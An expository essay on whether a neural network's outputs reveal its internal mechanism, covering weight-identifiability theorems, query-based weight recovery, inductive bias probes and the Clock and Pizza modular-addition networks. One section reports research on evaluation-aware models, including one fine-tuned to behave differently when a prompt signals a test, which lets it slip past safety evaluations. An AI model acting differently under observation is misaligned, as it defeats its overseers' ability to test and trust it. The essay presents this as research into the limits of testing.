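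For the recurrent network and its twin, experiments on input and output give $D^* = 0$, so no number of trials can tell them apart. With recordings of a single interior unit, the odds in favour of the recurrent network, when it is the true one, reach 20 to 1 on average after about 17 trials, even though the simulated sensor is wrong a tenth of the time. With recordings of all four units, this takes about four trials. Each trial therefore multiplies the odds by roughly 1.2 with one unit and roughly doubles them with four.

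He and colleagues also prove that, for any delay the experimenter chooses, every recurrent network has a feed-forward network whose output matches it at that delay. But the match holds only at that delay, and they point out that another recording or intervention breaks every equivalence they constructed. An experimenter who also read the output at other times might therefore be able to tell the two networks apart without looking inside them. The proof is a serious problem for a test with a fixed protocol, but less of one for a tester who can keep inventing new experiments.

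Networks can produce the same answers through different mechanisms even when nobody designs them to. When He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to track parity, all of them reached 100% accuracy. The team then looked for the smallest set of units that carried the running parity in each network. To test a set, they replaced its activations with those from another input and checked whether the output now followed that other input more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks choose the same answers, but their full output probabilities may differ and could give some clue to the mechanism.

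The language-model results are a looser case because the models didn't behave identically. The team examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seed. The task was to complete a sentence with the name that had appeared only once, and accuracy ranged from 91% to 99%. In two runs, a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer) carried the answer. Four runs needed two heads, three needed three, and in the remaining run the smallest set the team found had five. The result is a good reason not to infer a mechanism from an accuracy score, but a full record of each run's outputs might still have been informative.

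### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block describes a much more extreme pair in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, where he argues against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. In his thought experiment, programmers list every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. The user's answer narrows the list, and the machine picks again. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

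This machine would converse as well as a person for an hour, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun before the conversation began. He claims only that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence, whatever the behaviour. He says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they talked and traded with us but processed information quite differently.

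The obvious reply is that the table is too big. Block cites an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and allows a hundred to an hour. That makes $10^{1500}$ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. A table for a language model runs into the same trouble almost at once. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of inputs exactly 20 tokens long is

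$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

Llama 3.1 8B has about $10^{10}$ weights, so it can't contain an entry for each.

Block answers that his opponents were defining intelligence, and that a merely possible counterexample refutes a definition. This is a fair answer to those opponents. In 1978, Dennett responded to an early version of the argument by suggesting that the definition also require an intelligent system to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that Dennett was conceding his point, because the new condition makes intelligence depend partly on internal processing. Block also thought the condition was either too weak or too strong. If a system only has to postpone the explosion, a version of his machine might pass, and if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail.

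The reply from size is a good one for someone who wants to know how an actual chatbot works, rather than to find a definition. It adds the premise that the mechanism has to fit in a limited amount of memory. This is a fact about the inside of the system, but it is easy to learn from the size of the file. The premise excludes the complete table. It also implies that a network which replies sensibly to far more inputs than it could store must use the same parts to work out many different replies.

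The premise does much less to narrow down the remaining mechanisms. Carrying digits, adding by rotation on a helix, and combining a rough size with a last digit would all fit easily into Llama, as would a table for a small task. A table of the 10,000 sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark used would leave Llama about 800,000 weights per entry, so even a perfect score on those sums would not by itself rule out memorisation. But there are about $10^{40}$ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so correct answers to a random selection of those sums would be strong evidence that a model was following some procedure, though they would not show which one.

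Block also suggested a smaller machine, with a limited table and a set of conversational tricks. It might do as well as most people, because people get bored and misread things. Its size is hardly an objection, and it is closer to what sceptics about language models have in mind.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each generate a single image. Each network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the image, which is a complete record of the network's behaviour on those inputs. Each hidden unit's activations across the same pixels also form an image, so researchers can see how the network builds up the final picture.

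One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and software bred variations of the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, to train other networks to produce the same image. The images matched, but the hidden units looked radically different.

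Kumar and colleagues describe the trained networks as having a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that a network handles one thing with several disconnected mechanisms, as if it had one way of doing arithmetic for calculus and another for physics. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator, for example, changing the colour of someone's hair might also change the leaves behind them. The evolved networks came closer to what they call a unified factored representation, with one mechanism for each thing and little interference between mechanisms.

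Changing the weights brings this difference into the open. The researchers vary one weight gradually and redraw the image at each step. If $f$ and $g$ are the two networks, with weights $\theta$ and $\phi$, then at the start

$$f_\theta(x) = g_\phi(x) \quad \text{for every pixel } x$$

but nothing makes the images stay equal once someone changes $\theta$ or $\phi$. Suppose one network draws both eyes with a single mechanism and the other draws each eye separately. A change to one weight might then widen both eyes in one picture and distort a single eye in the other. Kumar and colleagues report that the networks closer to a unified representation were dramatically better at varying the underlying concepts in this way.

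The researchers still judge by outputs here, but the outputs come from altered networks, which the second premise doesn't allow. Ordinary training also alters weights, so a customer who can train a model further through its developer's service may get some evidence of this kind without seeing the weights, by checking how far what the model learns in one context carries over to others.

Networks that draw one picture each show that identical behaviour can go with very different internal organisation. But they are so unlike language models that they are weak evidence that large models are fractured. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models are fractured, and worry that this would limit how well they generalise and learn.

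### Tests that cover only some situations

The skull networks produce the same output at every pixel in the frame, whereas a safety test covers a tiny fraction of what users may type. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines the consequences for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend across all situations. Two hypotheses about a model's alignment are "normatively indistinguishable" under a test if they assign the same probability to every possible set of test results.

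Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all possible interactions and $\mathcal{H}_E$ the finite set that can occur in test $E$. A hypothesis $\theta$, which might be a goal or a set of rules, determines the probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$ that the model takes action $a$ after history $h$. The variable $z$ stands for any clue about whether the model is being tested, such as the style of a prompt. The theorem has three assumptions.

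1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on $\mathcal{H}_E$.
2. The hypotheses include some on which behaviour can depend on $z$.
3. Two different hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, imply the same behaviour on $\mathcal{H}_E$ and different behaviour elsewhere.

It follows that

$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad \text{for every dataset } D \text{ the test can produce}$$

and no result of the test can favour either hypothesis. The proof is short. The probability of an interaction is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the model's moves. The evaluator's moves have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, and by the third assumption so do the model's.

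Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that has to cross a grid containing deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails along the bridge, but in real use only half do. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another takes the safe path where it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut where it doesn't. A third relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. All three pass the test, so the result can't show which of the three an agent is.

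The third assumption contains almost the whole conclusion, and the proof would work without the second. Santos-Grueiro says that this is not a universal impossibility result. A tester could expose both unsafe agents by adding some layouts without guardrails, whereas no choice of inputs would separate the two parity machines. The unknown in the lava example is behaviour that nobody has tested yet, and knowing the mechanism matters there mainly because it would help to predict that behaviour.

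The second assumption does give a reason to worry about the untested cases. If a model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested, it may behave differently in exactly the situations a test leaves out. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to train Llama-3.2-3B to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model's behaviour changed when the prompt only implied one. The experiment didn't measure how often models turn out this way when nobody intends it.

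Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in real use can differ:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z; R)}$$

Here $V$ is the largest difference that the setting can make to the probability of any kind of action, and $I(Z; R)$ is how much information the clues carry about whether the setting is a test or real use. If the clues carry 0.02 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms), the difference is at most 20 percentage points. If they carry none, the model acts the same way on average in both settings, so a tester can make results more informative by making tests harder to recognise. Even realistic tests can miss rare failures, though. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a test of 1,000 perfectly realistic conversations has about a 0.1% chance of catching it.

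## When behaviour does reveal what is inside

Mathematicians have proved that, for some kinds of neural network, a tester who could try every possible input and read every output exactly would be able to work out every weight, apart from differences that have no effect on the output. No real test comes close to this, but weaker evidence can also reveal part of a network's structure if the tester already knows something about the network or can watch how it changes with further training.

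### Functions that fix the weights

The oldest of these theorems concern networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, its bias, and applies tanh to the total. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, never affects the network's output. Neither does reversing the sign of a unit's bias and of every weight into and out of it, since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x) makes the reversals cancel out.

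Robert Hecht-Nielsen, an early researcher on neural networks, asked whether any other changes preserve the output. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that none do in tanh networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output), provided the network has no redundant units.

Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, proved a similar theorem for recurrent networks. The idea behind it is already visible with one unit. Let $b$ be the weight into the unit and $c$ the weight out of it. For small inputs $x$, the output is

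$$c\tanh(bx) = cb\,x - \tfrac{1}{3}cb^3x^3 + \dots$$

Two such units that agree for every $x$ must have the same $cb$ and the same $cb^3$. If a tester finds that $cb = 6$ and $cb^3 = 24$, then $b^2 = 4$, so either $b = 2$ and $c = 3$, or $b = -2$ and $c = -3$, which differ only by the harmless change of sign. If the unit only multiplied, without tanh, the tester would learn only that $cb = 6$, and $b = 1$ and $c = 6$ would fit equally well. The output reveals more than the product of the weights because tanh is curved. Albertini and Sontag's full theorem covers many other curved functions and holds for all weights except a vanishingly small share that satisfy certain polynomial equations.

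Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extend the result to tanh networks with any number of layers, and Charles Fefferman gave the full proof in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994). The proof treats the output as a function of complex numbers. Over the complex numbers, tanh shoots off to infinity at evenly spaced points, its poles. For a first-layer unit with weight $w$ and bias $\theta$, using the version $\tanh(x/2)$, the poles are at

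$$t = \frac{(2m+1)\pi i - \theta}{w} \qquad \text{for every whole number } m$$

The spacing of the poles determines the weight, up to its sign, and their position then determines the bias. In the next layer, infinitely many new poles cluster around each of these. One can count the layers by keeping only the points that others cluster around, and repeating this until none are left. The number of rounds is the number of layers.

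The proof needs some conditions. If one unit had poles at the odd-numbered points along a line and another had them at the even-numbered points, together they would look like one unit with poles at every point. Fefferman and Markel therefore exclude networks in which certain ratios of weights are simple fractions. They also exclude zero weights, zero biases, and biases of equal size within a layer.

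Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, settled the tanh case in full, without such conditions. They also show how much depends on the choice of function. Let $\rho$ be a function that equals its input between 0 and 1, and stays at 0 below that range and at 1 above it. Then

$$\rho(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(2t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(2t-1)$$

for every $t$. Any unit of this kind can be replaced by two, either of those by two more, and so on. Infinitely many networks of different sizes therefore compute the same function, and complete knowledge of the function can't determine which of them is in the box.

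These results don't provide a practical way to recover weights. Fefferman's argument requires knowing the output exactly, because a tiny error in measuring it at ordinary inputs can greatly change the calculated positions of the poles.

### A ReLU network with two units

Many networks use a simpler function, ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

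$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 2) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1)$$

At $x = 2$ the first unit contributes 6 and the second 15, for a total of 21. Swapping the two units or scaling either one leaves the output unchanged. Scaling a unit means multiplying its incoming weight and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number. For example, scaling the first unit by 10 turns it into $0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(20x - 20)$, which still contributes 6 at $x = 2$.

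A tester who knows only that the network has two ReLU units in one hidden layer can recover everything else from a graph of $f$. The graph is flat up to $x = -1$, has a slope of 5 from there to $x = 1$, and has a slope of 11 after that. The corners show where the units switch. The changes in slope, 5 and 6, give the size of each unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight. A corner doesn't show whether its unit is on to the right or to the left, but here both units must be on to the right, because the graph would slope downwards at the far left if either were on there.

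This reasoning fails for some networks that look just as simple. The following two compute the same function, a ramp that rises from 0 at $x = -1$ to 2 at $x = 1$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-1-x)$$

The units in the first network turn on as $x$ rises and those in the second turn on as $x$ falls, so swapping or scaling units cannot convert one network into the other. Neither network has a redundant unit, since a ramp with two corners needs two units.

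Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, show how far both patterns extend to deep networks. Whenever the input and every hidden layer are at least two units wide, some settings of the weights are identifiable up to swapping and scaling, and so are all settings close enough to them. The number of independent ways to change the function is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the function. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has nine weights and biases, so there are seven independent ways to change its function.

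But "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, meaning the number and sizes of the layers, not to settings of the weights. They also construct a whole region of networks that have no redundant units, yet whose weights can vary continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the output. So removing redundant units is not always enough to make a ReLU network identifiable.

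### Recovering weights in practice

When a ReLU network has several inputs, its corners form surfaces. With two inputs, a first-layer unit switches along a straight line such as $2x - y + 3 = 0$. A deeper unit switches along a line that bends where it crosses an earlier unit's line.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used these bends to recover weights from queries alone. Their program searches the input space for places where the slope of the output changes. It fits a flat surface to each one and checks whether the surface continues far away without bending. Surfaces that don't bend belong to the first layer, and their equations give its weights. For deeper layers, how much each surface bends gives the weight between two units.

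They proved that the method works at any depth if the right surfaces cross. In experiments they recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors. Some of the networks had learned to recognise handwritten digits. The program missed a few second-layer weights. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because the weight between two units never affects the output if the units are never on at the same time.

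Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, use a different method that also works for activation functions other than ReLU. They train new networks to copy the outputs of the unknown one. A copy of the same size usually stops improving before it matches the original. For one target with four hidden units, none of 20 copies of that size learned to match it exactly. Copies with at least twice as many units did much better, but they also contained spare units. The researchers therefore train many large copies and compare their units. Units that recur across copies probably belong to the original, while the spare ones differ from copy to copy. Merging the recurring units gives a network of roughly the original's size.

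The method recovered 118 of 150 artificial networks designed to be difficult, 111 of them with exactly the right number of units. Results were more mixed for networks trained to classify images. The recovered version was less than 1% too large for one network with 256 hidden units, but 92% too large for a ReLU network trained on colour photographs.

*Sequencing the Neurome* (Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues, 2024) recovered much larger networks by assuming more. It assumed that the architecture was known, that the weights started from a standard random distribution, and that ordinary gradient-based training then adjusted them. Real networks are nearly always made this way, and assuming so rules out most conceivable weights before the first query. The program trains several copies of the network and repeatedly queries the original on inputs where the copies disagree, since those are the most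 informative. With 5.5 million queries, it recovered all of a network's roughly 1.6 million parameters to within 0.0001. The copies had the same number of units as the original, and Martinelli and colleagues had thought recovery with copies of that size infeasible. The program often failed on networks with a narrow layer between wider ones. Llama 3.1 8B has about 5,000 times as many weights as the largest network it recovered.

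| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The tester knows the form of the network | With the clipped function $\rho$, infinitely many networks compute the same function. Goldfeder and colleagues also need the architecture and the usual kind of training |
| The network has no redundant parts | If two units have identical inputs, weights and biases, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output |
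| Outputs are precise | Adding noise to the outputs defeats Rolnick and Körding's method. Martinelli and colleagues need scores or probabilities, not just the chosen class |
| The tester can choose inputs freely | A fixed set of inputs may miss the places where a unit switches |

The second assumption is less safe than it looks, because redundant units could be much more common in the networks people use than among all possible networks. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, calls tanh networks with redundant units a "vanishing minority" of all possible ones, but training does not pick weights at random from all the possibilities.

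Free choice of inputs has limits too, because nobody can make infinitely many queries. Xia and Xu (2025), in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, prove that no finite set of samples definitively identifies a ReLU network with one hidden layer, even if it has no redundant units. If the number of units is unknown, this is because three extra ReLU units can always add a narrow bump between the sampled inputs and leave the function unchanged everywhere else. The practical methods avoid this problem by assuming that the network has no such bumps, or by fixing its size in advance.

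### The width of a language model

Language models meet few of these conditions. Their inputs are separate tokens, so a tester can't change an input by a thousandth to look for a corner, and users often see only the chosen tokens. But a tester who can see the score of every token can still discover one internal fact, the hidden width. This is the length of the list of numbers from which the model computes those scores.

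The last step of the computation multiplies that list, the hidden vector $h$, by a fixed matrix $W$ with one row per token, so the scores are $z = Wh$. Suppose a tiny model has five tokens and a hidden width of two, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three prompts produce the following hidden vectors and scores.

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Scores of the five tokens |
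|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 3, 5 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1, 3, 4, −1, 10 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10, 5 |

The tester sees only the scores, five for each prompt. C's scores are exactly three times A's minus B's. For the last token, for example, 3 × 5 − 10 = 5. Any further prompt would also give some combination of A's and B's scores, because every hidden vector is a combination of (2, 1) and (1, 3), and multiplying by $W$ preserves combinations. The scores therefore span only two of a possible five dimensions, and the hidden width is also two.

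In general, if the columns of $Z$ are the scores for many prompts and those of $H$ are the hidden vectors, then

$$Z = WH \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \operatorname{rank}(Z) \le d$$

where $d$ is the hidden width and the rank is the number of independent columns. For a model with 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,000, each new prompt would typically add a dimension until there were 1,000, and later prompts would add none. If the prompts are too alike, or the model leaves part of its width unused, the rank is smaller than $d$. Strictly speaking, then, the tester finds a minimum for the width. Real scores are also rounded, so the tester has to look for the point at which the leftover differences shrink to the size of rounding errors.

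Full output probabilities work as well as scores. The logarithm of a token's probability is its score minus a number that is the same for every token, so subtracting the first token's logarithm from the others removes that number. The resulting differences are again a fixed matrix times $h$, and in the toy model they still span two dimensions. This calculation can't be done from the chosen tokens alone.

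The scores do not reveal the hidden vectors themselves. Doubling the first column of $W$ and halving the first number in every hidden vector would leave every score as it was. More generally, for any invertible matrix $A$,

$$WH = (WA)(A^{-1}H)$$

So the tester learns how many numbers the model has available at this step, but not what any of them stands for. Even inferring the count depends on knowing that the last step is a matrix multiplication, because a lookup table could contain the same scores without any hidden vectors.

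### Inferring structure from how a model generalises

A tester who can train a model further can also get evidence about its internal structure by training it on a few examples of a new task and seeing how it handles other cases. Its answers depend on which cases it treats as similar. Its tendency to favour some answers over others is called its inductive bias. Researchers use similar reasoning when they try to infer a model's goals from how it generalises.

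Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turn this into a test, which they call an inductive bias probe. It needs no access to the model's internals, unlike probes that read activations. In one example, they apply it to a model trained on sequences of moves along a line with five positions, where each move goes left, right or stays put. The moves "right, right, left" and "right" both lead from position 1 to position 2. The test checks whether the model treats such sequences as equivalent.

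1. The researchers choose a world model, which is a rule that assigns each input $x$ a state $\phi(x)$. Here the state is the position at the end of the sequence.
2. They make up a small dataset $D$ in which the answer depends only on the state. For example, they might randomly give positions 2, 3 and 5 the answer 1 and the other two the answer 0.
3. They train a copy of the model on $D$ and record its predictions $m_D(x)$ for sequences it has not seen.
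4. They repeat this with many random datasets, starting each time from the original model.
5. They compare the predictions for pairs of inputs, using two measures.

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB is high if the model gives the same answer to inputs in the same state. D-IB is high if it often gives different answers to inputs in different states. Both are necessary because a model that gave every input the same answer would score perfectly on R-IB. Vafa and colleagues report both on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

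A transformer trained on the five positions scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the pieces, a transformer trained on millions of games scored 0.70 and 0.62. One that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on those games had not led the transformer to generalise by the state of the board. The trained models seemed instead to group different boards that allow the same next moves. This is enough for choosing a legal move, but not for a new task such as judging which player has more pieces. Models that scored better on the test also learned such tasks better, which is good evidence that the test measures something useful.

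Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment tested whether a transformer that could predict orbits had learned Newton's mechanics. The transformer had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted orbits in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. In Newton's theory, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made up 100 small tasks whose answers depended on this state and trained the transformer on them. They then measured how well its predictions for one orbit could be worked out from its predictions for another, and compared the results with those of a system that had the true state. The transformer often treated orbits in similar states as different and orbits in different states as alike.

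They then trained it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. A program searched for a formula that fitted the transformer's predictions, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't involve distance at all. For the system with the true state, the program found Newton's law every time.

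The individual formulas are weak evidence, because a search for a formula can return almost anything when predictions are poor. They don't show that the transformer computes cosines of cosines. The lack of a common law matters more. Part of this test also seems harsh, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit if the sun is far heavier. A record of positions might therefore not contain enough information to work out the mass, and so the force, in a new solar system. But this objection doesn't explain why distance was missing from some of the formulas.

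The results also reflect both the network and the method of further training. A network might represent the state well, but further training on a few examples might not be enough for it to use that representation. In their abstract, Vafa and colleagues say only that the models behave "as if" they develop separate rules of thumb for different tasks. Elsewhere they say that the orbit model "has recovered piecemeal heuristics", which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

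### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the transformer's failure partly to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and a network starts out with no information that neighbouring tokens are close together in space. Even after training, a probe for the coordinates in that network reached an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up.

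With these changes, what a transformer learned depended on its context length, the number of past positions it could see. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, so a Keplerian model fits an ellipse to the path so far and continues it. A Newtonian model works out the pull of the sun and applies it for one short step. For that, two positions are enough:

$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} - \frac{GM\,r_i}{|r_i|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

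The first two terms say where the planet would go if it kept moving in a straight line, and the last term is the sun's pull. Take a planet in a circular orbit of radius 1, with $GM = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.2$, the values Liu and colleagues used. If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), it would move in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the planet's actual next position to three decimal places.

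Liu and colleagues used probes to look for both kinds of quantity in the activations.

| Past positions visible | Probe for the force, $R^2$ | Probe for the shape of the ellipse, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The Keplerian transformer predicted more accurately, because fitting 100 points is less sensitive to noise than fitting two. Someone who assumed that better predictions meant a deeper grasp of physics would have mistaken it for the Newtonian one.

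The evidence for the two models is less direct than their labels suggest. It comes from examining the models' internals, but Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the force or the ellipse to see whether the predictions depended on them. An $R^2$ of 0.9 is also substantial, so each transformer had at least a rough version of the other's quantities. They also did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so it is unknown whether the Newtonian transformer would learn to predict forces from a few examples.

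Behaviour could still help to tell the two apart. A tester could change an early position while keeping the last two the same. A purely Newtonian model should ignore the change even if it can see 100 positions, whereas a model that fits an ellipse to all of them should change its prediction. This test isn't needed for the transformer with a context of two. Anyone who knows its context length and sees that it predicts orbits well can infer that it relies on some rule that needs only two positions, though not that it represents the force.

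### How this fits with indistinguishable machines

Behaviour leaves the mechanism undetermined only when two different mechanisms would produce the same outputs on every input the observer can try. The uniqueness theorems hold under assumptions about the network that rule out such pairs. The two machines that track parity remain indistinguishable because one has more states than it needs. Theorems about tanh networks do not rule out Block's lookup table, because it is not a tanh network.

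The theorems do not apply to other pairs because their outputs match in too few cases. The outputs of the noisy recurrent network and its feed-forward twin match at one delay, but Albertini and Sontag's theorem assumes that outputs match at all times. The outputs of the two networks that draw a skull match on a finite grid of pixels and could differ at points between those pixels.

The outputs also have to match exactly. If a tanh unit has an outgoing weight of one millionth, its incoming weights could take almost any value without visibly changing the output. For anyone working from real measurements, different networks with nearly identical outputs are a bigger obstacle than different networks with exactly the same outputs.

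The orbit experiments use evidence that the original argument excludes. Liu and colleagues read activations. Vafa and colleagues observed only outputs, but many of those outputs came from copies of the network they had trained further. Two networks could make identical predictions for every orbit and still get different scores on the inductive bias probe, much as the skull networks responded differently when researchers changed their weights.

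## Do two networks that add alike compute alike?

Researchers have studied this question most thoroughly in small networks that do clock arithmetic. In clock arithmetic, the total starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used the modulus 59, which gives 3,481 possible sums. They trained one-layer transformers on 80% of the sums and kept the networks that also got the other 20% right.

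Two of these networks gave the same answers but seemed to use different algorithms. Other researchers later re-examined them and concluded that both use the same algorithm.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Both algorithms start by placing the numbers evenly around a circle, with the number $a$ at

$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the modulus, and the frequency $k$ is a whole number that sets how far round the circle you move from one number to the next. With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, each step is 30°, as between hours on a clock.

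The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The number 2 is at 60° and 5 is at 150°, which makes 210°, the position of 7. Each candidate answer $c$ then gets the score

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for 6 and 8, and −1 for 1, which is on the opposite side of the circle. The network has coordinates and not angles, so adding the angles means multiplying coordinates:

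$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

Attention can do this because it scales the information it moves by amounts that depend on the input. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found the Clock in a trained transformer.

The Pizza algorithm avoids this multiplication by taking the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. For 2 and 5, this point is at an angle of 105°, half of 210°. Every pair that adds up to 7 has its halfway point on the same straight line through the centre, so the network only has to find which answer's line is nearest. The regions closest to each line look like opposite slices of a pizza.

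To score the candidates, the network must double the angle from 105° to 210°. Absolute values are enough for this, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The simplest version that Zhong and colleagues give scores 7 at 0.56, 6 at 0.50 and 8 at 0.47 for 2 + 5, so 7 wins. Trained networks use many more units and get closer to

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = |\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \cdot \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

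*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the units do this together. Each unit contributes a thin rectangle, and the rectangles add up to approximately the area under a curve. That area is exactly proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. In the paper's main example, the approximation was off by 3% to 5%. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls much the same process a majority vote, in which the errors of individual units cancel out.

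The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. The scores below are for one circle and modulus 12.

| Sum | Answer | Clock: right answer, next best | Pizza: right answer, next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 | 7 | 1.00, 0.87 | 0.97, 0.84 |
| 2 + 5 | 7 | 1.00, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.61 |
| 1 + 6 | 7 | 1.00, 0.87 | 0.26, 0.22 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1.00, 0.87 | 0, 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre of the circle. The halfway points for 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 are also at the centre. The three sums have different answers, so a single Pizza circuit can't solve any of them.

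Networks get around this by using several circles with different frequencies. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but some pairs come close. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined had circles with $k$ equal to 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 10, the extra factor is only 0.03 on the circle with $k = 3$ and 0.13 on the one with $k = 44$, but it is 0.93 on the one with $k = 17$, so that circle can still determine the answer. When the researchers left the Pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. The Clock network got all of them right with three.

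### Telling the two apart

The Pizza network had constant attention, so it could only add its two inputs together with fixed weights. The Clock network had ordinary attention.

Zhong and colleagues compared them with a test that requires internal access. They measured how the score of an answer changes when the position of either number shifts slightly. In the Pizza algorithm, it doesn't matter which number moves, because only their average counts. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of moving one number depends on where the other is. The average similarity of the two effects, which they call gradient symmetricity, was 99.37% for the Pizza network and 33.36% for the Clock network.

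Their other measure, distance irrelevance, requires only the scores. Let $L$ be the score of the right answer to each sum. Then

$$q = \frac{\text{average spread of } L \text{ among sums with the same } a-b}{\text{spread of } L \text{ among all sums}}$$

The value of $q$ is close to 0 when the difference between the two numbers largely determines the score, as the extra factor in the Pizza formula implies. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

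"The Clock and the Pizza" also restricts the Pizza network to one circle at a time and compares its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Because both formulas contain the factor $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in scores that matched the Pizza formula exactly, so the 75% doesn't show that the network partly uses the Clock method.

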